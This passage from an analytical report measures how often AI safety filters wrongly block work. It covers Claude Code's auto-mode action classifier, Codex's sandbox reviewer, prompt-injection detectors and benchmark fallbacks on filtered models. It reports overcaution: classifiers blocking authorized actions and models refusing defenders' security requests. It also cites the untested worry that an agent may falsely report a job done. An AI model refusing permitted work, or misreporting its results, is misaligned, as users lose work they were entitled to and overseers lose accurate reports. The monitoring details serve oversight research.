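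### Two readings of the 0.4%

Anthropic's description of the 10,000 tool calls leaves open whether they include calls that skip the classifier. If they do, the classifier's error rate on the actions it reviews is higher than 0.4%:

Rate per reviewed action = rate per action / share of actions reviewed

If 0.4% is the share of all calls wrongly blocked, and the classifier reviewed 20% of calls, then it wrongly blocked 2% of the calls it reviewed. The first stage flagged 8.5% of calls, so the reviewed share can't be much lower than that, and the error rate per reviewed call is at most about 4.7%. If the sample instead contains only reviewed calls, 0.4% is the rate per reviewed call, and the rate across all calls is lower.

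The difference affects predictions of how often a session will have a mistaken block. The table is based on a session of 200 actions, 40 of which the classifier reviews, and on the assumption that errors are independent.

| The 10,000 calls are | Rate per action | Rate per reviewed action | Chance of a mistaken block in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tool calls | 0.4% | 2% | 55% |
| Reviewed calls only | 0.08% | 0.4% | 15% |

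OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions inside a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to files and the network. In a mode called Auto-review, a second agent judges requests to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the company's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The denial rate is therefore about 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions.

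Whether Claude Code's filter looks stricter than Codex's depends on what Anthropic counted. Anthropic's 0.4% rate is more than five times Codex's 0.07% if it is a share of all actions, but less than half of Codex's 1% if it is a share of reviewed actions. Both comparisons are rough because the two products send different kinds of actions for review. OpenAI measured its approval rate on actions that users had approved, and users may have approved some actions they should have stopped.

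### From actions to sessions

Gusto's figure of about 10% is a share of session transcripts. If errors are independent and occur on 0.4% of actions, the chance of at least one block is 10% after about 26 actions and 55% after 200. The two published rates are therefore compatible if Gusto's sessions are fairly short, or if the blocks are concentrated in a few sessions.

This is not a clean test of either rate, because the users differ and Gusto's figure includes correct denials. If half of the affected sessions had only correct denials, 5% of sessions would have a mistaken one. At 0.4% per action, a session would need about 13 actions to reach that rate, instead of 26. Chad Kunsman, a Gusto engineer, told Vorwerck that the classifier was right on the rare occasions when it stopped him, though other teams may have had a different experience.

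Gusto's denominator may also include sessions that didn't use auto mode. Kunsman switches to another mode for sensitive work on production systems, and a session spent entirely in that mode can't contain an auto mode denial. If half of the transcripts came from auto mode, 20% of the auto mode sessions had a denial.

Sessions also vary in length, which changes the result even if the average stays the same. Suppose 90% of sessions have five reviewed actions and 10% have 200, an average of about 25. If the filter mistakenly blocked 0.4% of actions, 7.3% of sessions would have a mistaken block, compared with 9.4% if every session had the average length. Three-quarters of the affected sessions would be long ones, so a user who mostly runs long sessions would learn little from the company-wide rate.

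An organization's settings can also change the rate of mistaken blocks, even with the same classifier. By default, auto mode trusts only the working directory and its configured remote repositories. Anthropic advises organizations to list their other trusted repositories, storage and domains so that the classifier stops blocking routine internal work. A company that skips this step will probably see more mistaken blocks than one that doesn't.

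### Requests that leave the scope unclear

On difficult tasks, the false positive rate per action can be far higher than 0.4%. In the April 2026 stress test, Ji and colleagues found that auto mode's classifier blocked 31.9% of the authorized actions it reviewed. Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test in November with newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The tasks involved canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting files or branches. An action counted as authorized if the benchmark's reference answer allowed changes to everything the action targeted.

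The researchers then submitted the same actions to the filters again, once with the original request and once with a sentence stating what the agent was allowed to change. They also measured mistaken blocks on a separate set of banking and Slack tasks.

| Product | Authorized actions blocked in the first run | Resubmitted, original request | Resubmitted, scope stated | Banking and Slack tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
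| Claude Code | 19 of 52 (37%) | 42% | 2% | 12% |
| Codex | 12 of 116 (10%) | 10% | 3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen Code | 15 of 49 (31%) | 29% | 2% | 13% |

Claude Code's 37% is about 90 times Anthropic's 0.4%, but the two rates come from very different work. An employee's ordinary session includes many routine commands, while the tasks behind the 37% are mostly deletions and other changes that are hard to undo.

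Anthropic and the benchmark also label actions differently. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized. If a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier is supposed to block the cancellation. The benchmark counts that block as a mistake if the agent guessed correctly. Many of Claude Code's 19 false positives may therefore be blocks that Anthropic intended, like those in the safety margin of its chat filters. The drop from 42% to 2% supports this explanation, since the actions were the same and only the request became clearer. Yang and colleagues took the clearer instructions from the reference answers, and real users would rarely write such complete ones.

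These blocks added little safety. In the first run, Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of 24 unauthorized actions (46%), compared with 37% of authorized ones. None of the three products blocked unauthorized actions significantly more often than authorized ones, though the samples were small.

Replacing Claude Code's classifier model with the more capable Claude Opus 5.5 increased mistaken blocks on the banking and Slack tasks from 23 to 134 of 224 authorized actions. The increase occurred because the new model refused all 197 requests for a second-stage judgment, and Claude Code blocks an action if it gets no verdict. Missed dangerous actions fell from ten of 24 to one, so an evaluator who looked only at those would have considered the new model a great improvement.

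### Retrying and stopping

The harm from a mistaken block depends on what happens next. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent tries another approach, and the system prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. In the original design, a run with no user present ended when it reached either limit. The current version skips the blocked action and lets the agent keep working, according to Anthropic's documentation.

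Anthropic describes the cost of a false positive as a single retry. To see how much this helps, compare it with a filter that ends the run at the first block, so that the user has to start again from the beginning. If a task needs n reviewed actions and the filter wrongly blocks each with probability p, the average numbers of actions needed to finish are:

With retries: n / (1 − p)

With restarts: ((1 − p)^(−n) − 1) / p

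The table uses p = 0.4% and assumes that errors are independent and that an agent needs only one new action to replace a blocked one.

| Actions in the task | Chance of no mistaken block | Extra actions with retries | Extra actions with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 90% | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 45% | 0.8 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 4 | about 12,500 |

With retries, the extra work is 0.4% of the task at any length. With restarts, it is about 6% for the short task and 54% for the one with 200 actions, and the longest task becomes practically impossible. A filter that stops runs therefore needs a much lower error rate than one that allows retries, especially for long tasks. An agent that saves its progress would lose less than the table shows, because it could resume near where it stopped.

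Real systems fall between these two cases. In OpenAI's example, Codex found a safer alternative after four of the seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. If the same share, 43%, of Claude Code's mistaken blocks led to a stop, a session of 200 reviewed actions would have a 29% chance of at least one interruption, compared with a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block. Seven denials are too few for a reliable estimate, but Trębacz and colleagues also report that Codex continues successfully after more than half of denials.

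The delay caused by an interruption also depends on the time of day. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three finished pieces of code to review. If such an agent had stopped to ask a question at 11 p.m., it would have lost six hours of work, whereas during the day the engineer might have answered within minutes.

Retries help much less if the filter blocks each one for the same reason. If errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance that the filter wrongly blocks three given actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million. So when a harmless session reaches the limit of three, the classifier has almost certainly misclassified something the task requires. At the 37% error rate from the ambiguous tasks, the chance would be 5% even with independent errors.

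The limit of twenty, by contrast, applies to the total for the whole session. At a rate of 0.4% per reviewed action, an agent would collect twenty mistaken blocks after 5,000 actions on average. A very long session could therefore reach the limit even if the classifier never repeated a mistake.

Users can sometimes overrule the filter. To do so in Claude Code, they have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Writing "you can force-push" isn't enough to let the agent overwrite a branch's history, because it doesn't name the branch. In Codex, a user can approve a denied action for one retry, but OpenAI's reviewer checks it again and may still deny it. A mistaken block that the user has to overrule is a greater burden on them than a single retry by the agent.

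A retry can also succeed without giving the user the intended result, because the safer alternative may accomplish less. Measuring this requires checking finished tasks. In the original runs by Yang and colleagues, only 32 of Claude Code's 128 operations tasks ended in the correct state. Mistaken blocks can't explain most of the 96 failures, because there were only 19 of them. Thirteen tasks ended with changes outside the permitted scope, so at least 64 failures involved neither problem. When the requests stated the permitted scope, 94% of tasks ended correctly, but the clearer requests also helped the agent choose the right targets.

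### Harm in flagged sessions

In its case for auto mode, Anthropic also reported in August 2026 that 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Anthropic counted an action as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database.

Anthropic examined only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model graded the harm and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Because the denominator is flagged sessions, taking 6.3% as the risk of an ordinary session would greatly overestimate that risk. If the safety systems flagged 1% of sessions in each mode, flagged sessions with serious harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.024% of all auto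 mode sessions.

The comparison between the modes also depends on how many sessions were flagged in each:

Share of all sessions = share flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions, the share of all sessions with serious harm would be 0.063% for manual approval and 0.072% for auto mode, so the ranking would reverse. The ranking reverses whenever auto mode sessions are more than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones. They may well be flagged more often, because they tend to run longer without interruption and so include more activity that could trigger a flag. But longer sessions also get more work done, so auto mode could cause less harm per action even if it caused slightly more per session.

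Users also chose their own mode, and those who approved commands by hand may have worked on riskier systems. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers avoids these problems, because each tester saw one clearly dangerous command and the classifier judged the same commands. The testers stopped 13.6% of them and auto mode stopped 89%. The experiment is much stronger evidence that auto mode catches obvious dangers, but it doesn't measure how often the testers or auto mode stop harmless work.

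### Prompt-injection detectors and finished tasks

Other filters check what an agent reads instead of what it does. They look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page, email or other text for the agent to follow. *AgentDojo* (2024) provided an early test environment for these defenses, with 97 tasks in areas such as office work and Slack. Developers can add a detector to an agent and measure how many tasks the agent still finishes.

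*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) used these tasks to test 15 detectors. Liu ran each task's correct sequence of tool calls without an agent or an attacker, which produced 339 harmless tool outputs. A task counted as blocked if a detector flagged any of its outputs. The table shows seven of the detectors.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% |
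| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% |
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0% | 0% |

The tasks average only 3.5 outputs each, yet the share of blocked tasks is up to about 3.5 times the share of flagged outputs. The ranking of the filters also depends on the unit. Prompt Guard 1 flags slightly more outputs than ProtectAI v2 but blocks far fewer tasks, because more of its false alarms fall within the same tasks. A developer who compared the two by output would therefore pick ProtectAI v2, which blocks more tasks.

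Tests on ordinary text would not have revealed the problem, because ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails. Tool outputs look different from such text, and PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a short message confirming a password update. Raising PIGuard's threshold until it flags only 1% of harmless outputs would prevent most of these false positives, but it would then catch just 2.1% of the injections in AgentDojo. Horizon-Labs catches 82.2% at the same false positive rate, so switching detectors would help a developer far more than adjusting PIGuard's threshold.

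Even the best results don't show that a detector is suitable for long coding sessions. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 339 outputs and none of another 1,533 from a customer-service benchmark. By the rule of three, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.16%, which would give a 27% chance of at least one false alarm in a session with 200 independent outputs.

Liu's task figures rest on the assumption that any false alarm makes the whole task fail for the user, because the system either drops the flagged text or stops to ask a person. Liu didn't run a working agent, which might finish some of these tasks without the flagged text. Suppose an agent finishes 90% of tasks without a detector, and PIGuard's false alarms affect 59.8% of tasks, easy and hard alike. If every affected task fails, the agent finishes 36%. If it can still complete half of the affected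 tasks that it would otherwise have finished, it finishes 63%, which is still a large drop with no attacker present. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defenses, including PIGuard, with working agents built on five models. They found that most of the defenses either made the agents considerably less useful or left them insecure.

Claude Code's injection detector limits the harm from false alarms by leaving the suspicious text in place and adding a warning. The agent still has the information it needs, though it may treat a harmless file with too much caution.

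## Outside benchmark runs on a filtered model

Most of the rates for deployed chats and coding agents come from the companies that run the filters. Outside testers can't see that traffic, but they can run a fixed set of tasks through a filtered model and count how often the filter triggers. Several did so in June 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. They were trying to measure the model's abilities and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had written some of the answers.

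*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an overview from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that testers using the API had to turn on the fallback themselves, while Claude Code switched models automatically and recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. A tester who read only the answers would have credited Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested Fable 5 before the launch with the fallback on. Its Intelligence Index combines ten tests, and most of the fallbacks came from science questions. The table also includes the company's separate figure for GDPval-AA, a test of office work, and three figures from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

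| Test | Share with a fallback or refusal |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA (office work) | 2% of tasks |
| Intelligence Index (ten tests combined) | about 8% of tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam (hard questions from many fields) | 9% of questions |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 9% of questions |
| Agents' Last Exam (long professional tasks) | about 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | nearly 100% |
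| ProgramBench (programming) | 100% of tasks |

The "nearly 100%" figure comes from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Vals AI, which ran the tests, mentions only "a high rate of refusals, especially on bio and cyber-related questions" in its launch note, *Claude Fable 5* (2026). All of these are flag rates, because none of the testers judged whether Anthropic had meant to block the tasks.

### Three ways to score a blocked task

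A tester can accept the weaker model's answer, count the task as a failure or leave it out. Let d be the share of tasks that the filter diverts, u the pass rate on untouched tasks and w the pass rate on diverted ones. The three scores are:

Accept the fallback: (1 − d) × u + d × w

Count a failure: (1 − d) × u

Leave the task out: u

The first two scores differ by d × w, the credit for diverted tasks that still ended in a correct answer, so readers can estimate a diversion rate that the tester didn't publish. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with fallbacks accepted and 55.56% with refusals counted as failures. The difference is 37.6 points, so the filter diverted at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have diverted more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.6% correctly by itself. Leaving out the diverted questions would give a score between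 89% and 100%.

Vals AI gave more detail in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), its test of the next version. It reported how many tasks needed a fallback, which is enough to calculate the third score.

| Test and model | Diverted | Fallback accepted | Counted as failure | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 38–44% | 93.2% | 55.6% | 89–100% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.0% | 79.0% | 86.5% |
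| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 195 of 262 | 22.9% | 10.7% | 41.8% |

Terminal-Bench measures command-line work. SRE Bench covers site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running, and its highest score is almost four times its lowest. The model passed 28 of the 67 untouched tasks, and 32 of the 195 diverted tasks ended in a pass.

Accepting the fallback measures what a customer gets from the product with the fallback on. Counting blocked tasks as failures suits a developer who uses the API without a fallback. Leaving blocked tasks out estimates what the model can do on work that the filter lets through, but a comparison with other models is fair only if the tester rescores them on the same tasks. Comparing Fable 5.1's 41.8% on 67 tasks with another model's result on all 262 would be misleading.

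None of the rules cleanly separates the two models' work on long tasks, because the fallback can start partway through. Counting the task as a failure ignores the work Fable 5 did before the switch, which may be most of the task, while accepting the result credits Fable 5 with whatever Opus 4.8 added.

The choice matters less when the filter diverts few tasks. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam when fallback answers were accepted, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 answered 46% of the diverted questions correctly, counting all the diverted questions as failures would lower Fable 5's score to about 49%, still ahead of Opus 4.8.

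The scoring rules don't work on ProgramBench, where every task was diverted. Fable 5 scores zero if the tester counts diversions as failures and has no score if the tester leaves them out. If the tester accepts fallbacks, the score reflects Opus 4.8's help on every task. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First* reports that Fable 5 nevertheless topped the ranking.

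The loss to someone who uses the fallback can be much smaller than these refusal rates suggest. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 but lacks its extra safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists ProgramBench scores of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8. A customer whose tasks were all refused and sent to Opus 4.8 would therefore lose about five points, rather than the entire score they would lose without a fallback.

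### How an average over subjects hides the loss

Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. (Vals AI's launch note gives the first figure as 75.15%.) On GPQA Diamond, the same scoring change moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

An index is a weighted average, so each test contributes its own loss multiplied by its weight:

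Drop in the index = sum of (weight of each test × drop on that test)

Counting refusals as failures can't raise the score on any test, so no other test's gain could have offset GPQA Diamond's drop of 37.6 points. Because the Vals Index fell by only 0.22 points, GPQA Diamond's weight in it is at most 0.6%. In an equal average of 20 tests, its weight would be 5%, and its drop would lower the average by 1.9 points. The Vals Index thus gives graduate-level science almost no weight, or none, and its small drop doesn't measure how the filter affects scientists.

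Giving the affected subject more weight would make the loss visible, but the average would still not describe any particular user. If one of ten equally weighted subjects loses 40 points and the others lose none, the average falls by four, though a biologist may see the full 40-point loss and a lawyer none. Vals AI's launch note helped readers by naming the tests that fallbacks mainly affected: Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA, MMLU Pro and MMMU.

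### The denominators in Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built from projects that professionals had already completed, such as parsing financial filings or programming machine tools. Scripts check most of the results. On the 152 public tasks, Fable 5 in Claude Code passed 22.0%, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and 15.8% for Opus 4.8 in Claude Code.

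*Claude's Benchmark Problems* splits Fable 5's result into 22.8% on untouched tasks and 17.6% on diverted ones, and puts the share of refused tasks at about 35%. These numbers don't quite fit together:

0.65 × 22.8% + 0.35 × 17.6% = 21.0%

To get 22.0%, the diverted share would have to be (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6), or about 15%, rather than 35%. One possible explanation is that the 35% includes every task with a refusal at any point, while the 17.6% covers a narrower group in which Opus 4.8 did more of the work.

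The figures may also come from different sets of runs. The overall figure of 22.0% must average repeated runs of at least some tasks, because no whole number of passes out of 152 gives that rate (33 would be 21.7% and 34 would be 22.4%). Sun and colleagues did repeat runs for some configurations. The split may use one run per task. For example, nine passes on 51 diverted tasks and 23 on 101 untouched ones would give the split's 17.6% and 22.8%, with 34% of tasks diverted. The total would be 32 of 152, or 21.1%, only about one and a half tasks below the published 22.0%.

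The difference between 21% and 22% is unimportant, but the diverted share greatly affects the score if diversions count as failures. With a diverted share of 35%, Fable 5 would score 14.8%, slightly below Opus 4.8. With a share of 15%, it would score 19.3%, clearly above Opus 4.8. The benchmark also gives zero to any run without output, whether the agent refused, ran out of time or failed in some other way. To isolate the filter's effect, a tester has to record the reason for each zero.

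### Why diverted tasks aren't a fair comparison group

The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% doesn't measure the filter's effect, because subjects such as biology and cybersecurity trigger it, and tasks on those subjects may be harder or easier than the rest for any model.

Task length can also create a gap between the pass rates on diverted and untouched tasks. Long tasks give the filter more chances to intervene, and they are often harder. Suppose a model passes 40% of a benchmark's 50 short tasks and 10% of its 50 long ones. The filter diverts five short tasks and 30 long ones to a fallback model that is exactly as good. The pass rate is then 14% on diverted tasks (5 of 35) and 31% on untouched ones (20 of 65), even though the filter hasn't changed any results.

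Mid-task refusals are common in at least one field. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that on several of its benchmarks most of Fable 5.1's refusals came after the model had begun the analysis. In the median case, the model had already produced about 1,900 output tokens and run four commands. In 40% of these runs, it had opened a file in a format used for single-cell data. Screening only the opening prompts would probably have missed many of these refusals.

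GPT-5.5's results on Agents' Last Exam provide a rough check on whether the diverted tasks were harder. It passed 23.8% of the untouched tasks and 24.0% overall. If 35% of tasks were diverted for Fable 5, GPT-5.5 must have passed about 24.4% of that group, so the two groups were about equally hard for it. This makes difficulty a less likely explanation for Fable 5's gap, though a task can be easy for one model and hard for another. The sample is also small, and nine passes out of 51 would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 30%, which includes the 22.8% on untouched tasks.

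A better test would run the same tasks with and without the filter. The loss from diversion would then be:

Loss with a fallback = d × (unfiltered pass rate on diverted tasks − w)

In June, only Anthropic could compare Fable 5 with Mythos 5, because it hadn't released Mythos 5 to the public. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the company's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's Terminal-Bench trials hit a refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway, yet Fable 5 scored only slightly below Mythos 5. On this benchmark, the fallback seems to have recovered most of the score lost to refusals.

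### Reruns after the filters changed

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 soon after launch and later restored it with the stricter cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* compares the model's results before the suspension and after its return on two Mercor benchmarks. APEX-SWE tests software engineering. APEX-Agents covers corporate law, investment banking and management consulting, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026).

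| Benchmark | June launch | After redeployment |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, Integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| APEX-SWE, Observability | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| APEX-Agents | 43.6% | 43.3% |

In observability tasks, the model must find faults using the logs and measurements of running software. These tasks account for nearly all of the roughly ten-point overall drop on APEX-SWE. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier but doesn't report how many tasks the classifier diverted.

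The size of the drop suggests roughly how many tasks the filter diverted. Opus 4.8 passes 45.3% of APEX-SWE. If it does equally well on the Observability half, diverting every task there would have lowered the score by about 24 points. For the score to fall by 19.3 points, the filter would then have had to divert roughly 80% of the tasks, assuming that it diverted none in June. That is close to the 74% that Vals AI later measured on SRE Bench, which covers similar work. The estimate would be lower if switching models in the middle of a task also lowered the score.

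The filters on Fable 5.1 appear milder than those on Fable 5 for ordinary command-line work. Vals AI recorded fallbacks on 8.6% of Terminal-Bench tasks in September, about 59% less than the 20.9% in Anthropic's June runs of Fable 5. This nearly matches the 60% drop in interventions that Anthropic forecast for Claude Code sessions, but different testers ran the two tests, so the close match may be a coincidence. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026), which tests models on web-development tasks, also reports that Fable 5.1 "does security work now". The model succeeded in 58 of the paper's 63 runs.

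Artificial Analysis's figures can't confirm the improvement, because the company changed the unit. In June it reported fallbacks on about 8% of tasks, but for Fable 5.1 it reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of output tokens. For example, an index might have 900 short questions with answers of 2,000 tokens each and 100 agent tasks of 100,000 tokens each. If 80 of the short questions fall back, that is 8% of tasks, but fallback models write only 1.4% of the tokens. If 80 of the agent tasks fall back halfway through, that is also 8% of tasks, but fallback models write 34% of the tokens. Fallbacks could therefore have become either more or less common between the two reports.

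Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, and its *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores with safeguards on unless otherwise noted, including 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. These scores measure the model and its filters together, and separating the two would require the fallback rate and the scoring rule. The current leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, can't be used to separate them because it lists no Fable models.

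### Benchmark tasks and ordinary use

A benchmark run has a clear denominator, and anyone with access to the same tasks can repeat it on a later version. It can also show problems in particular kinds of work that a company-wide average hides. An engineer who diagnoses faults in live services has good reason to expect frequent fallbacks from Fable 5.1, while a consultant had little reason to worry about Fable 5's new classifier.

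But like the exam questions in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, benchmark tasks don't match the mix of subjects that people ask about. In version 1.1 of Agents' Last Exam, 45 of the 122 tasks (37%) come from health, the life sciences or the physical sciences. Artificial Analysis's figure of 8% of tasks therefore doesn't contradict Anthropic's figure of "less than 5% of sessions". The 2% on GDPval-AA is probably a better guide to office work, though a day's work may include many such tasks.

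Benchmarks, like single-prompt test sets, don't measure what a user does after a refusal. Vals AI and Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 at its highest effort setting, which may make runs longer than in typical use and give the filter more chances to flag something.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic keeps traffic for 30 days, which would have exposed the foundation's private questions. A benchmark's owner can avoid that risk by publishing the questions, but developers can then tune both the model and the filter to them.

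## What users bear when a filter is wrong

A benchmark run records that the filter stopped a task, but not what a person would have lost. One user may spend a minute rewording a question, while another may lose a paid account. Comparing these losses requires counting the people affected and the time they lose, as well as the number of flags.

### Measures of burden

A company could track the burden on its users with three measures:

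Share of users hit = users with at least one mistaken flag in a month / active users that month

Flags per affected user = mistaken flags in a month / users with at least one

Minutes lost per completed task = (minutes spent getting past mistaken flags + minutes spent on tasks that users abandoned because of them) / completed tasks

The minutes include abandoned tasks because a filter that makes people give up at once would otherwise seem to cost nothing.

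The table shows the measures for a hypothetical product with 10,000 users, 200 of whom are security professionals. An ordinary user loses one minute to a mistaken flag, while a professional loses ten because they are usually in the middle of a longer job.

| | Ordinary users | Security professionals | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 9,800 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Users hit | 196 (2%) | 120 (60%) | 316 (3.2%) |
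| Mistaken flags | 196 | 1,200 | 1,396 |
| Flags per affected user | 1 | 10 | 4.4 |
| Minutes lost per user | 0.02 | 60 | 1.2 |

The company could truthfully report that the average user loses about a minute a month to its filter, even though the average security professional loses an hour. Security professionals are 2% of users and receive 86% of the mistaken flags, so their share of flags is 43 times their share of users. The same ratio would show whether mistaken flags disproportionately affect biologists, clinicians or people who write in a particular language or dialect.

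Suppose the professionals also start 4,000 tasks that month and abandon 100 of them because of a flag, after an hour's work on each. They lose (12,000 + 6,000)/3,900, or 4.6 minutes, per completed task. If the abandoned work weren't counted, the figure would be 3.1 minutes.

### Refusals among security defenders

The burden can also vary widely within a profession. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them), 34.3% of requests about malware analysis and none about reading logs. The overall rate of 12.2% would understate the burden on a defender who mostly hardens systems and overstate it for one who mostly reads logs. Refusal rates also differed by model, at 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. All three models date from 2024, so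 the differences between tasks are more informative today than the rates themselves.

Most of the refusals that Campbell and colleagues recorded were of prompts without security terms such as "exploit" or "payload", although they call this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. The models refused 30.5% of prompts with such terms and 11.2% of the others. These rates imply that only about 120 of the 2,390 prompts contained the terms, and that those prompts account for about one in eight refusals. In the paper's own analysis, a classifier that used the overall meaning of a prompt also predicted refusals much better than one that used attack terms and claims of authorization. A defender therefore can't avoid most refusals just by choosing different words.

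The highest rate in the paper is 50%, for prompts that contain both an attack term and a statement that the user has permission. By the same arithmetic, only about ten prompts had both, so the true rate could easily be 25% or 75%.

The students could reword a question or do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues argue that an autonomous agent may have neither option, and could leave a system exposed while reporting that it had finished the job. They didn't test this claim, and coding agents often find another way to proceed after being blocked.

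### When one flag affects later requests

A mistaken restriction on an account can affect everything the user does next, while a mistaken refusal withholds only one answer. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI launched on February 5, 2026, was the first the company treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picks out material about cybersecurity and a slower model that then judges how risky it is. OpenAI uses these judgments to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to record strikes against accounts.

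The slower model's precision on a deliberately difficult test set was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for replies, so about three-quarters of the replies it flagged were neither harmful nor high-risk. Precision on real traffic could be higher, because most real requests are easier to judge, or lower, because harmful ones are rarer. The correct flags also include legitimate high-risk work by penetration testers.

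On February 12, a paying Codex user noticed that the tool had become slower and felt different. The user turned on logging, found that the older GPT-5.2 had answered, and posted the log as *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026). In the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a message apparently from the company told affected people to verify their identity to "regain" access and promised to add notifications about rerouting. Users therefore seem to have received no notice at first, and the restriction seems to have applied to accounts rather than single requests. The user later reported that the rerouting had returned despite verification.

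Some of the flags may have come from a bug. In a Hacker News discussion that usefulposter started, a commenter wrote that a bug had mistakenly flagged users for cyber abuse and that OpenAI appeared to have fixed it. This is a user's account, not a statement from OpenAI.

A short calculation shows how much the unit of the restriction matters. Suppose a user sends r requests a day and the filter wrongly flags each with probability p. One flag moves the account to a weaker model for D days, and each new flag restarts the period. A request then goes to the weaker model if the filter flagged anything in the previous D days:

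Share of requests rerouted = 1 − (1 − p)^(r × D)

The table uses 100 requests a day and a period of seven days, and assumes that flags are independent.

| Requests wrongly flagged | Rerouted if only the flagged request moves | Rerouted if one flag moves the account | Rerouted if three flags within seven days move the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.9% | 97% |

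With a one-flag rule, an error rate of one in 1,000 is enough to send half of a user's work to the weaker model. Requiring three flags mostly solves the problem for this user but does little for someone who works in security and whose requests trigger the filter ten times as often.

OpenAI still uses account history, but the consequence can be milder. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that a high volume of risky-looking requests can trigger extra checks on every request from an account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Activity in Codex can also affect requests in ChatGPT. The user waits for each check and gets the answer if it passes, or can choose a faster but weaker model instead. The burden is therefore mostly delay. If a check took 20 seconds, a user making 100 requests a day would wait about 33 minutes. Reporting a mistake with the feedback button doesn't lift the checks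 immediately.

A restriction triggered by one person can also affect many others. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a business that uses the API without giving each of its customers an identifier can lose access for its whole organization. If one of its 1,000 customers triggers the restriction, the other 999 lose the service too. If the business provides identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the customer concerned, after warnings and a human review. The company expects its safeguards to affect only "a small portion of traffic", which doesn't show what share of users or organizations would be affected.

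### The same work with different consequences

VPNLab's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026), which draws on a report by 404 Media, describes refusals in Claude Code and account bans in Codex in October and November 2026. The affected users were reverse engineering their own devices, which means working out how a program or device functions from the finished product. One banned user, who had worked on Samsung televisions, put the loss at about $500.

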